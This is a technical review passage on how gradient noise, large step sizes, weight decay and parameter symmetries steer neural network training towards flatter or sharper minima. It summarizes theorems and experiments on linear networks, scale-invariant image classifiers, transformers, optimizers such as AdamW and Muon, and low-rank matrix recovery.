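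ReLU networks can also have equal noise terms without exactly equal norms. Ziyin, Li and Ueda trained one with 20 inputs, 200 hidden units and 20 outputs on noisy labels to reproduce its input. The two noise terms became equal, but the norms of the two layers were only roughly equal.

### One attracting point for each symmetry direction

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to many continuous symmetries. It covers symmetries that change the weights θ by a small multiple of Aθ, where A is a symmetric matrix. For rescaling, A is diagonal, with entries 1 for the incoming weights and −1 for the outgoing weights, and for scale invariance it is the identity. The matrix symmetries of linear networks and attention layers also have this form.

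Gradient flow conserves C = θᵀAθ for each such symmetry. If g is the gradient on a batch, the symmetry implies that g·Aθ = 0, so one step changes C by exactly η²gᵀAg. Moving the weights along the symmetry direction, from θ to e^(sA)θ, changes the gradient to e^(−sA)g. In coordinates that diagonalize A, with eigenvalues μ_i, the step then changes C by

η² Σ μ_i e^(−2sμ_i) g_i².

Every term falls or stays constant as s increases, whereas C rises. The average change is therefore zero at no more than one point, unless it is zero along the entire curve. Ziyin and his co-authors call this point a noise equilibrium, and the drift leads towards it from both sides. The theorem also covers weight decay.

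The equilibrium can lie at infinity. Scale invariance is the main example, because A has only positive eigenvalues and, without weight decay, noise makes the weights grow forever.

Each curve of equivalent weights has its own equilibrium, so the theorem does not determine which function the network learns. The equilibrium on each curve does not depend on the starting imbalance, which gradient flow would preserve. The paper notes that the theorem also holds for full-batch gradient descent, but that stochastic gradient descent reaches the equilibrium much more easily in practice because full-batch gradients vanish at a minimum. Mini-batch gradients also vanish there if the network fits every example exactly. Ziyin and his co-authors consider this case irrelevant for large language models, which train on far more text than they could fit exactly.

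### Flatter or sharper

At a minimum of the squared error, the noise in the batch gradients depends on two things for each output: how strongly the output responds to changes in the weights, and how noisy its labels are. If the label errors of different outputs are uncorrelated, the total noise is proportional to the sum over outputs of

(label variance) × (average squared gradient of the output).

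The trace of the Hessian is the same sum without the label variances. Minimizing the noise therefore minimizes the trace when all outputs have equally noisy labels, which is always true when there is only one output. If some outputs have much noisier labels than others, the outputs with less noisy labels contribute little to the noise even when they are very sensitive to the weights.

The two-layer linear network makes this precise. Let V be the incoming weights, U the outgoing weights, M the matrix to learn and k the number of outputs, and take the loss ½‖UVx − y‖², where y is Mx plus label noise. At a minimum, the noise is balanced when

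VΣVᵀ/tr(Σ) = UᵀNU/tr(N),

and the trace of the Hessian at any minimum is

k·tr(VΣVᵀ) + tr(Σ)·tr(UᵀU).

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, combine the two. With K = N^(1/2)MΣ^(1/2) and D = (KKᵀ)^(1/2), the trace at the noise equilibrium is

k·√(tr(Σ)/tr(N))·tr(D) + √(tr(Σ)·tr(N))·tr(N⁻¹D).

The lowest trace of any minimum is 2√(k·tr(Σ)) times the sum of the singular values of MΣ^(1/2), which does not depend on N. The two expressions are equal when N is a multiple of the identity. Doubling all the label noise does not change the equilibrium, because only the outputs' noise levels relative to each other matter.

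For example, suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs learns to copy its input, with Σ equal to the identity. The label noise of the second output has a standard deviation s times that of the first.

| Noise ratio s | Trace at the noise equilibrium | Largest eigenvalue there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 145.7 | 72.1 |

The flattest minimum has trace 8 and largest eigenvalue 2 in every row. At s = 10, the hidden unit that produces the low-noise first output has an incoming weight of 0.375 and an outgoing weight of 2.67. Its connection to the noisy second output is zero on average, but the noise in that connection's gradient is proportional to the unit's incoming weight. Shrinking the incoming weight reduces this noise, and the outgoing weight must grow to keep the function the same. The larger outgoing weight adds little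 noise because it multiplies only the small errors of the first output.

Whether noise flattens or sharpens the minimum also depends on where training starts. Gradient flow from a balanced start ends at a minimum with trace 8, so noise with s = 10 leads to a sharper minimum. If gradient flow ends with both incoming weights at 3 and both outgoing weights at ⅓, the trace is 36.4, so the same noise leads to a flatter minimum.

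The trace grows without bound as s grows, but only in the limit of a small step size. In the last row of the table, the sharpness exceeds 2/η once η is above 0.028, so the equilibrium is unstable. *Neural Thermodynamics* tested a two-layer linear network with two outputs and found that sufficiently unequal label noise brought training to the edge of stability, with the sharpness slightly below 2/η. The gradient noise also rose late in the sharpening, which the theory does not predict. The paper attributes this rise to higher-order effects of the step size.

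Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to linear networks of any depth L in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of N, the trace at the equilibrium lies between constant multiples of L√κ and Lκ. They prove that the equilibrium is the flattest minimum only if the label noise is the same in all directions. They point out that earlier proofs that label noise favours flat minima covered only networks with one output, where this condition always holds. In the example above, their formula for very deep networks gives a trace (1 + s)²/(4s) times the lowest possible value, or about 3 times that value at s = 10.

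Their experiments support the direction of the effect beyond linear models. In fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, on regression and classification tasks, more unequal label noise led to a larger trace. The increase levelled off when the noise was very unequal, which they attribute to training runs that were too short to reach the equilibrium. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched from small batches to the full training set.

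Xu and colleagues also suggest that this could explain why transformers sharpen when they learn to predict text, since words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. Their theory for linear networks with squared error does not establish this.

Weight decay moves the equilibrium. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, the balance condition for two layers with weight decay of strength λ becomes

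η(P − Q) = 2λ(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²),

where a and b now stand for all the weights of each layer. Strong decay makes the norms equal and strong noise makes the gradients equal. In the copying example, decay therefore pulls the weights back towards the flattest minimum, while in the regression example with inputs (±1, ±10) it pulls them away from it.

### Scale-invariant losses

On a scale-invariant loss, as in full-batch descent, a step with batch gradient g adds η²‖g‖² to the squared weight length ‖w‖², and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Let G be the average squared batch gradient for weights of length one. At length ‖w‖ it is G/‖w‖², so growth and decay cancel when

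‖w‖⁴ = ηG/(2λ).

The effective learning rate η/‖w‖² then settles at √(2ηλ/G). With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, this is 0.01.

Noise can therefore prevent the sharpness reduction that Lyu and colleagues proved for full-batch gradient descent. Their result relies on the weights shrinking until their direction oscillates, and with noise the weights may stop shrinking before then. At an effective learning rate of 0.01, oscillation starts only at minima with spherical sharpness of about 200, so it does not reduce sharpness at flatter minima.

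Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, describe where the weights spend their time once the length has settled. They first assume that the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction perpendicular to w. In continuous time, the probability density of a direction θ is then proportional to

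e^(−L(θ)/T), with T = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))),

where d is the number of weights. This is the distribution of a physical system with energy L at temperature T. If weight decay λ plays the part of pressure p and half the squared weight length that of volume V, the settled length satisfies the ideal gas law pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2.

This distribution favours flat minima only mildly. Among minima with equal loss, the density at low temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of the curvatures across the manifold. For the three-weight loss of the previous section, the weights would spend about 29% of their time at minima whose spherical sharpness is more than twice the lowest value. Lowering η or λ would not change this share, whereas full-batch descent with weight decay goes to the flattest minimum.

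The assumption of equal noise in all directions matters here. If no example's loss depends on the third weight z, batch gradients and their noise have no component along z. Weight decay then shrinks z to zero while noise maintains the other two weights, and training ends at the flattest minimum.

Real networks have unequal noise, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues replaced the loss in the formula with an unknown function that depends on the noise, and tested only the predictions that do not require knowing this function. They trained a small, fully scale-invariant image classifier with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many learning rates and weight decay strengths. The weight length matched the theory except when both were large. They also predicted how the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how widely the weights spread, changes with the learning rate and weight decay.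 After smoothing, the measurements agreed with the predictions to within about 3%. These tests concern only the length and spread of the weights, so they do not show whether the weights favour flat directions.

### How general the results are

The formulas for a single step are exact for any step size, but the results about where training ends rely on approximations for small steps. Ziyin, Li and Ueda use the continuous-time noise model, as do Sadrtdinov and colleagues. *Neural Thermodynamics* and Xu and colleagues replace stochastic gradient descent with gradient flow on the loss plus η/4 times the average squared norm of the batch gradient, and find the minimum of this sum as η goes to zero. Neither paper proves that training reaches this minimum. Xu and colleagues add that large learning rates might suppress the sharpening, and that their approach cannot describe the edge of stability.

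The exact sharpness formulas also require linear networks, and label noise that is independent of the inputs and persists at the minimum. Huang and Deng distinguish labels that change at random during training from labels corrupted once and then kept fixed. A network large enough to fit the fixed labels exactly has no gradient noise at the minimum, so the drift stops.

These results support a preference for low gradient noise rather than a general preference for flat minima. Low gradient noise coincides with a low trace in some models and conflicts with it in others. Two linear networks with the same architecture and target can reach minima of very different sharpness when they differ only in label noise.

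Noise may still favour flat minima in a way that the symmetry arguments do not cover. A common explanation, which Huang and Deng describe, is that gradient noise is strongest along the steepest directions and so pushes the weights out of sharp valleys more readily than out of flat ones. They caution that the noise can align poorly with these directions in practice. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed weights repeatedly leaving sharp valleys for flatter ones early in training, before becoming confined to one. Stronger noise prolonged this phase and made a flat final minimum more likely. This mechanism can operate in the same run as the law of balance, because it selects between separate valleys while the law of balance moves the weights along a single connected curve.

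## Experiments on nonlinear networks

The theorems on finite steps cover linear networks, smooth losses near a manifold of minima, or very small learning rates. Practical networks break several of these conditions at once. Theory and experiment agree most closely for image classifiers with normalization layers and full-batch training. There is much less evidence on mini-batches, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) and transformers.

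### Spherical sharpness in image classifiers

In 2022, Lyu and colleagues tested their sharpness-reduction theorem on VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier. They added batch normalization after every layer with weights, including the last, so that rescaling all the weights together leaves the output unchanged. They also replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function. In ordinary classification, sharpness vanishes merely because the outputs keep growing. The final normalization prevents this by fixing the spread of the outputs, which also makes the lowest possible loss about 0.094 rather than zero.

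They trained this network on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1 and weight decay 0.0005. It classified every training image correctly after about 680 steps, when its test accuracy was 69.1%. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, spherical sharpness kept falling and test accuracy rose to 72.0%. Near step 50,000 the training loss spiked and then recovered within a few hundred steps, and test accuracy later reached 84.3%.

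The slow phase is consistent with the theorem. With ηλ = 0.00005, 47,000 steps correspond to about 2.4 units of the theorem's path, which is long enough for a visible drift. But 12.3 of the 15.2 points of improvement came after the spike, which the theorem does not describe. Lyu and colleagues note that such large spikes do not always lower sharpness.

The run departed from the theory in other ways too. Spherical sharpness began far above 2 divided by the effective learning rate and fell to about that level within a few steps, long before the weights were near a minimum. In a 200-step sample from the middle of training, it stayed above that threshold, whereas the theory predicts that the two values repeatedly cross. Lyu and colleagues saw these crossings in matrix completion and in linear regression with batch normalization. They attribute the mismatch to the image classifier's rougher loss,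 which would require a much smaller η and λ to match the theory. Training with those settings would have taken too long, since a full-batch run on CIFAR-10 already took seven days.

They repeated the experiment with ResNet-20, a residual network. One version was fully scale-invariant but used ReLU, which the theorem excludes. The other was the standard architecture, where only some of the weights are scale-invariant, so they measured spherical sharpness over those weights alone. Spherical sharpness fell in both versions.

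| Network | Steps to fit the training set | Test accuracy at that point | Test accuracy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant VGG-11 | 680 | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| Scale-invariant ResNet-20 | 4,700 | 60.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard ResNet-20 | 4,400 | 67.5% | 80.4% |

Lyu and colleagues calculated these sharpness values from 5,000 training images. They used the current weights because finding the nearest minimum at every check would have taken too long, so the curves include some effect of the oscillation.

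### Removing normalization or weight decay

When Lyu and colleagues trained the scale-invariant VGG-11 without weight decay, spherical sharpness hardly changed after the first few steps and test accuracy stayed at 66.4%. The network and its starting weights were the same as in the run with weight decay, so this result supports the claim that scale invariance does not reduce sharpness on its own.

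The comparison without normalization is less informative. Test accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.3% after the network fitted the training set, so there was no late improvement. But removing normalization changes the functions the network can compute, and Lyu and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to 0.01 at step 7,000 to keep training stable. Spherical sharpness is not meaningful for the unnormalized network, so the experiment cannot show whether gradient descent was still reducing sharpness in some other sense.

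One experiment varied the strength of weight decay on a subset of 2,000 images, with η = 0.1 and up to 400,000 steps. According to the theorem, weaker decay should produce the same drift, but more slowly.

| Weight decay λ | Units of the theorem's path in 400,000 steps | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.00005 | 2 | 51.1% |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 52.5% |
| 0.0005 | 20 | 55.1% |

Spherical sharpness fell in every run with decay, and more slowly when the decay was weaker.

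Another set of runs kept ηλ at 0.00005 while η ranged from 0.00001 to 10. On a scale-invariant loss, this is equivalent to fixing η and changing the length of the starting weights by a factor of up to 1,000. With the smallest η, training reached the edge of stability only after it had fitted the data. Still, all the runs ended with nearly the same spherical sharpness, and their best test accuracies lay between 52.7% and 54.6%. As the theory predicts, the length of the starting weights affects when the flattening begins but has little effect on the end result.

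All these runs used the full training set at every step. Lyu and colleagues also cite an earlier mini-batch experiment by another group, which started ResNets from minima with poor test accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent with weight decay escaped these minima and reached good accuracy, while training without decay did much worse. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' account, but gradient noise was also present and may have contributed.

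### Matrix completion

Matrix completion is the task of recovering a whole matrix from some of its entries. Lyu and colleagues generated a random 50×50 matrix of rank 2 and revealed 800 of its 2,500 entries. Their model was a product UVᵀ of two 50×50 matrices, so its rank was unconstrained. They divided the product by the root mean square of its entries at the revealed positions, which makes the loss scale-invariant, and trained the model by gradient descent with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

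The training loss soon came close to zero, but the test loss, the mean squared error over all the entries, was 1.12. Since the entries of the target have a mean square of 1, predicting zero everywhere would have given a slightly lower loss. From about step 2,000, spherical sharpness dropped steeply and the test loss fell to 0.013. The gap between the second and third singular values of the recovered matrix widened at the same time, so the matrix was approaching rank 2.

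The same sequence appeared with 400 to 1,600 revealed entries, and for a 100×100 matrix with 1,600 to 3,200. The main evidence in these runs is that the test loss started to fall only when spherical sharpness did, long after the model had fitted the revealed entries. A low-rank result alone would prove little, because gradient descent from small weights tends to find low-rank matrices even without normalization. The paper leaves open why a flatter solution should have a lower rank.

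### Where gradient flow would end

Sharpness usually rises to 2/η during training, which can hide a preference for flatter minima. Kreisler and colleagues therefore track φ, the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. They first proved that φ never increases for products of scalar weights under certain conditions, then tested whether the same holds for other models.

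The simplest model they tested has an output that is linear in the input, but its coefficients are differences of squared weights, u₊² − u₋². They could calculate φ efficiently for this model. They ran 100 experiments on random data, with step sizes η equal to 85% or 99% of the value at which even the flattest minimum becomes unstable. In the run they describe in detail, φ stayed constant until the sharpness crossed 2/η and then declined to about 2/η. Across all runs, about 78% of the 70,539 steps lowered φ, and the largest increase in a single step was about 0.1% of 2/η.

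For neural networks they had to simulate gradient flow numerically from each checkpoint until the loss was below 0.00001. This took so much computation that they used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a fully connected network and VGG-11, and 100 images for ResNet-20. They checked φ every 100 steps. In all three networks φ fell to 2/η, apart from occasional slight increases early on, while the ordinary sharpness rose to the same value. They saw the same pattern in fully connected networks with tanh and ReLU units, and on a second image dataset.

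In these networks, finite steps lead to flatter minima than gradient flow would reach from the same weights, but only about as flat as stability requires. This does not require a rescaling symmetry, because the main fully connected network used hardtanh, a clipped linear function, and neither hardtanh nor tanh has that symmetry. The results for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 are harder to interpret because both networks contain batch normalization, so part of the fall in φ may reflect longer weights rather than a flatter direction.

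### Drift of the imbalance

Medeiros (2026), in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability*, measured how far finite steps move the quantities that gradient flow conserves. Medeiros trained small ReLU networks without biases, using full-batch gradient descent on 200 points in 20 dimensions drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. With steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers drifted by less than 0.003%.

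At larger step sizes, the total drift was proportional to η^1.16 over four orders of magnitude in η. Drift is proportional to η in directions where training runs until the error is gone, as in the two-weight model, and to η² in directions where training stops long before that. A network with many Hessian eigenvalues has directions of both kinds, so the exponent falls between 1 and 2.

The exponent rose from 1.07 for two layers to 1.72 for eight. With squared error it grew with network width and exceeded 1.6, while with cross-entropy it stayed between about 1.0 and 1.1. Two-layer linear and ReLU networks gave nearly the same values, 1.10 and 1.08, so the kinks of ReLU seem to matter little. With Adam the exponent was only 0.56, so cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten reduces the drift by a factor of less than four, compared with about 14 for gradient descent.

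These experiments confirm that the conservation laws hold in nonlinear networks and break gradually as η grows. They do not measure whether the drift makes the layers more balanced or the minimum flatter. The flatter minimum can be the less balanced one, as in the earlier regression example with inputs (±1, ±10).

### Unpredictable final sharpness

Liang and Montúfar proved that, for products of weights, the final sharpness becomes unpredictable near the largest step size that allows convergence. To look for this effect in a nonlinear network, they trained a ReLU network of depth three on two classes of CIFAR-10 with squared error. Every run started from the same weights and lasted 5,000 steps, and only the step size varied.

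At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At larger ones, small changes in the step size produced very different results, and the final sharpness took almost every value below 2/η. The same two regimes appeared with momentum and with cross-entropy. With momentum and small steps, though, the final sharpness clustered instead of following the threshold that Cohen and colleagues had predicted.

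They also fixed the step size, added weight decay and varied the starting weights over a two-dimensional slice of the weight space. The map of final losses was fractal, with starts that led to good solutions, poor solutions and divergence interleaved at fine scales. The final sharpness was similarly irregular. Similar patterns appeared without weight decay.

A single run with large steps is weak evidence about flatness, because a slightly different starting point could have led to a minimum several times sharper or flatter. In both regimes, the final sharpness stayed near or below the upper limit of 2/η, even where it was otherwise unpredictable.

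### Loss spikes from shrinking weights

The shrinking of normalized weights, which restarts the oscillation in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, can also destabilize training. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, analyze networks in which only some weights are scale-invariant. Let u be the weights of one normalized layer and ρ the spherical sharpness of the loss with respect to u alone. The sharpness of the whole network is then at least ρ/‖u‖², because the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian is at least that of any block on its diagonal. Gradient descent can be stable only if

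‖u‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2).

This is the usual condition that sharpness must not exceed 2/η, expressed as a lower limit on the length of one layer's weights. They predict spikes in the loss using a similar limit, with the curvature along the gradient in place of the largest curvature.

Li and colleagues ran a controlled test on handwritten digits, using a network with four hidden layers of 512 tanh units. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent with η = 0.003 and weight decay between 0 and 0.03. Stronger decay produced larger loss spikes with batch normalization or layer normalization, which rescales each example's activations separately, but not without normalization. In a five-layer version with batch normalization, stronger decay also led to higher ordinary sharpness at the end of training. The spikes lined up with periods when the norm of a layer's weights was below the predicted limit. This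 match holds only for sustained crossings below the limit, because Li and colleagues first discarded brief ones, which need not cause a spike.

Stronger decay also produced more spikes in ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, and in a transformer with 187 million parameters that Li and colleagues trained with AdamW on 100 billion tokens of text. They used decay strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the transformer, with a peak learning rate of 0.001. At that peak, ηλ for the nonzero strengths was 10 to 20 times as large as in Lyu and colleagues' main image experiments. When Li and colleagues switched off decay for the feedforward layers, spikes became rarer and the training loss was lower.

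Ordinary sharpness can rise under stronger decay while spherical sharpness falls. Li and colleagues do not report spherical sharpness over training, so their runs do not show whether the spikes led to flatter directions. In Lyu and colleagues' VGG-11 run, test accuracy rose most after a spike, whereas Li and colleagues' transformer trained better with fewer spikes.

### How scale-invariant are transformers?

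Transformers are only partly scale-invariant, but measurements suggest that many of their weight matrices behave almost as if they were fully scale-invariant. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) tests this in a 124-million-parameter language model by measuring how the loss responds when one matrix is rescaled. Under four optimizers, the loss became less sensitive to rescaling a typical matrix as training went on, and the matrix's gradient became more nearly perpendicular to its weights. This happened both with ordinary training and with Hyperball, which keeps the norm of each matrix fixed.

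*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (Li, 2026) measured the angle between gradients and weights in a small language model after 48,000 steps. The average cosine over 24 matrices was within a few ten-thousandths of zero, as scale invariance requires. But two unrelated random matrices of size 384×1536, the size of some of those in the model, have a typical cosine of only about 0.0013. Near-perpendicularity alone is therefore weak evidence of scale invariance, and the direct test of rescaling is stronger evidence.

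Even exact scale invariance would not make AdamW behave like gradient descent. Suppose the weights are (3, 1) and the gradient is (−1, 3), which is perpendicular to them. With learning rate η, the gradient step is η(1, −3), which is also perpendicular to the weights and lengthens them by an amount proportional to η². Adam rescales each coordinate separately, which in its simplest form turns the step into η(1, −1). This step is not perpendicular to the weights, so it lengthens them by an amount proportional to η.

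This difference appears in practice. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (Ding, 2026) splits the change in squared weight norm into three parts: the part of the update that points along the weights, the squared length of the update, and weight decay. In a language model with about 70 million parameters, the first part made up 88% to 94% of the total size of the three while the weights were growing. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) removed the growth in norm caused by the perpendicular part of each update in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, and the training curves barely changed.

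In the sharpness-reduction theorem, this perpendicular growth ends each burst of oscillation. If this growth is negligible under AdamW, the theorem's cycle cannot occur there in the same form.

### Steps that ignore the size of the gradient

On a scale-invariant loss, plain gradient steps shrink as the weights grow, but Muon's steps do not, because Muon discards the gradient's size. Li calculates that without weight decay, the weight norm grows as t^(1/2) after t steps of Muon, compared with t^(1/4) for stochastic gradient descent.

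With weight decay, the weight norm settles where growth and decay cancel, as it does under stochastic gradient descent. If every update has the same length and is uncorrelated with the weights, the direction of the weights then turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives more exact formulas for AdamW and Muon that account for momentum. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the simple formula gives 0.014 radians per step, however small the gradient is. Under plain gradient descent, the direction almost stops turning near a minimum between bursts of oscillation. Normalized gradient descent, which also takes steps of fixed length, can keep reducing sharpness near a minimum, but none of these studies measures spherical sharpness under AdamW or Muon.

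The upper limit on sharpness is also less certain. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, Muon remained stable above the threshold that bounds Adam and RMSprop. The paper leaves Muon's own stability limit as an open question. Within each optimizer, sharper solutions tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance (correlations of 0.45 to 0.69).

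Sharpness is difficult to measure in large language models because the Hessian is too large. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness by perturbing the weights, and the estimate closely followed the true value throughout pretraining of a model with about 14 million parameters. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) proposes another substitute for the Hessian-based measure and checks it on small CIFAR-10 networks at several batch sizes. For normalized layers, though, a fall in ordinary sharpness may only reflect an increase in the norm of the weights.

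### Layer balance under practical optimizers

Conservation laws hold approximately in some modern architectures. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) reports that when vision transformers were trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ten random seeds per set-up, the errors in the conserved quantities stayed bounded. The starting balance can therefore still influence where training ends, as it does under gradient flow.

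Adam breaks these laws even in continuous time. For two-layer linear networks and attention layers, *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) finds no conserved quantity under a continuous-time version of Adam, except when each layer is a single number. In that case the flow conserves |u| − |v| instead of u² − v², so in the two-weight model, two positive weights change at the same speed. Starting from (2, 0.1), this flow ends at (2.33, 0.43) with sharpness 5.61, whereas gradient flow from the same start ends with sharpness 4.46. The loss and its symmetry are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the optimizer.

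No experiment described here isolates a symmetry as the cause of flatter minima in a transformer or under AdamW or Muon. Removing normalization also changes the network's functions and stability, and changing the optimizer alters the noise and the path of training. Fixing the weight norms, as Hyperball does, would give a cleaner test of scale invariance, because the network can still compute the same functions but weight decay can no longer change the effective learning rate. However, the Hyperball runs measured sensitivity to rescaling, not spherical sharpness. The closest test of rescaling symmetry is by Medeiros, who used activation functions ranging from homogeneous to non-homogeneous. The exponent of the drift changed with the degree of homogeneity, but the networks were small and the reported result does not cover the flatness of the minima.

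## Whether flatter minima compute different functions

Large steps, weight decay and gradient noise can all lower the sharpness of the minimum that training reaches. This can reduce test error only if the flatter minimum computes a different function. Moving along a rescaling symmetry can lower sharpness but leaves every prediction unchanged, so balancing a network's layers cannot by itself reduce its test error.

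### Flattening with and without a change of function

A small diagonal linear network shows both effects. Its output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, so it is a linear model in x with coefficients β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂. We train it on one example, with input (1, 2) and target 2, using the loss ½(output − 2)². Every minimum satisfies β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, and its sharpness is (u₁² + v₁²) + 4(u₂² + v₂²).

| Coefficients (β₁, β₂) | Non-zero weights | Sharpness | Prediction for input (1, 0) |
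|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | u₁ = 4, v₁ = 0.5 | 16.25 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | u₁ = v₁ = √2 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | u₂ = v₂ = 1 | 8 | 0 |

Balancing u₁ and v₁ lowers the sharpness from 16.25 to 4 without affecting any prediction. Going from the balanced minimum with β = (0, 1) to the balanced one with β = (2, 0) also lowers the sharpness, from 8 to 4, but changes the prediction for the new input.

For given coefficients, the lowest sharpness that rescaling can achieve is 2(|β₁| + 4|β₂|), which depends only on the function. Among the minima, this value is smallest at β = (2, 0). The flattest minimum therefore predicts new data correctly if the target is twice the first input, but not if it equals the second input. A theorem linking flatness to good predictions must assume something about the data that rules out the second case.

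*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* studies a setting where all minimizers make the same predictions, so flatter minima do not compute different functions there. Marion and Chizat leave data with many exact fits to future work.

Spherical sharpness does not depend on the length of the weights, so when it falls, the network usually computes a different function. In batch-normalized regression, for example, gradient descent with weight decay moves along the solutions that fit the data exactly to the one with the smallest coefficients. The exception is when norm shifts between separately normalized layers, which leaves the function unchanged.

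Balancing can also affect the function indirectly if it happens before the network has fitted the data, because gradients depend on the balance between layers.

### Low-rank matrix recovery

The clearest theorems concern the recovery of an unknown d₁×d₂ matrix M of low rank r from m measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product LRᵀ, where L and R have at least r columns and possibly many more. With few measurements, many matrices fit the data exactly. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) study which of these matrices the flattest minima represent. They measure flatness by the scaled trace of the Hessian, which divides the curvature along L by d₁ and along R by d₂. For square matrices this is the ordinary trace divided by the dimension.

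If the measurements cover the whole matrix, the scaled trace at a minimum is 2(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²), and the flattest minima, the balanced minima and the minima with the smallest weights are the same. With partial measurements they can differ. In the diagonal network above, the flattest minimum has β = (2, 0), but the minimum with the smallest weights has β = (0, 1).

In general, the flattest minima represent the matrix X that fits the measurements and has the smallest ‖D₁XD₂‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. D₁ and D₂ weight the rows and columns of X by how strongly the measurements respond to them. The factors 1 and 4 in the diagonal network are weights of the same kind. Minimizing the nuclear norm is a standard way to find low-rank matrices, so flatness favours low rank when D₁ and D₂ are close to the identity.

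Ding and colleagues prove that, with random Gaussian measurements, every flattest minimum recovers M exactly with high probability once m exceeds a constant times r·max(d₁, d₂) and the smaller dimension exceeds a constant times log m. For a 100×100 matrix of rank 2, r·max(d₁, d₂) is 200, while the matrix has 10,000 entries. They prove similar results for low-rank matrices with sparse errors and for networks with one hidden layer, quadratic activations and fixed output weights.

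Their guarantee for matrix completion is weaker. It ensures only a small relative error and requires a larger share of revealed entries, of order √(r·log d/d) for d×d matrices. Ignoring constants, this is about 3% of the entries for a rank-1 matrix with d = 10,000, whereas nuclear norm minimization needs roughly 0.1%. In their simulations, the flattest solutions recovered the matrix exactly with fewer entries than the theorem requires.

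These results suggest a possible explanation for why test loss and spherical sharpness fell together in Lyu and colleagues' matrix completion runs. They do not prove it, because their model was normalized and their sharpness measure was the largest eigenvalue, not the trace.

### Deeper matrix factorizations

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extend the connection to products of L matrices in which no hidden layer is narrower than the smaller of the input and output dimensions. For each matrix M that fits the data, they find the lowest Hessian trace among all its factorizations, which removes the effect of the symmetries.

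The measurements satisfy the restricted isometry property if, for every matrix of sufficiently low rank, the average squared measurement is within a factor 1 ± δ of the matrix's squared size. In that case, the lowest trace is within a factor 1 ± δ of a constant times ‖M‖_*^(2−2/L). This expression grows with the nuclear norm at every depth L above one, so the flattest solution has nearly the smallest nuclear norm of any exact fit.

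Recovery is approximate, with a squared error of at most 8δ/(1 − δ)² times the squared nuclear norm of the true matrix. If the true matrix has two equal singular values and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 16% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. A separate theorem for Gaussian measurements shows that the error shrinks roughly as (d₀ + d_L)/n, where d₀ and d_L are the input and output dimensions and n is the number of measurements.

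The choice among exact fits affects the error. Given n measurements of a d_L×d₀ matrix, the exact fit with the smallest Frobenius norm has an expected error of 1 − n/(d₀d_L) times the squared Frobenius norm of the true matrix. With 500 measurements of a 50×50 matrix, the expected error is 80% of that squared norm.

The preference for low rank also depends on the architecture. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that if all layers are diagonal, the lowest Hessian trace grows with the sum of σ^(2−2/L) over the singular values σ, up to a rescaling by the data. As the depth L increases, the exponent approaches 2 and the preference for sparse solutions disappears. Full matrices keep the preference because the Hessian includes off-diagonal weights, even where these are zero.

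### Two-layer networks with homogeneous activations

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and activations that are homogeneous of degree c, such as ReLU (c = 1) and the square (c = 2). The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the labels come from a multi-index model, meaning they depend on only a few directions of the input. There are n = d training examples and at least as many hidden units, so many networks fit the data exactly.

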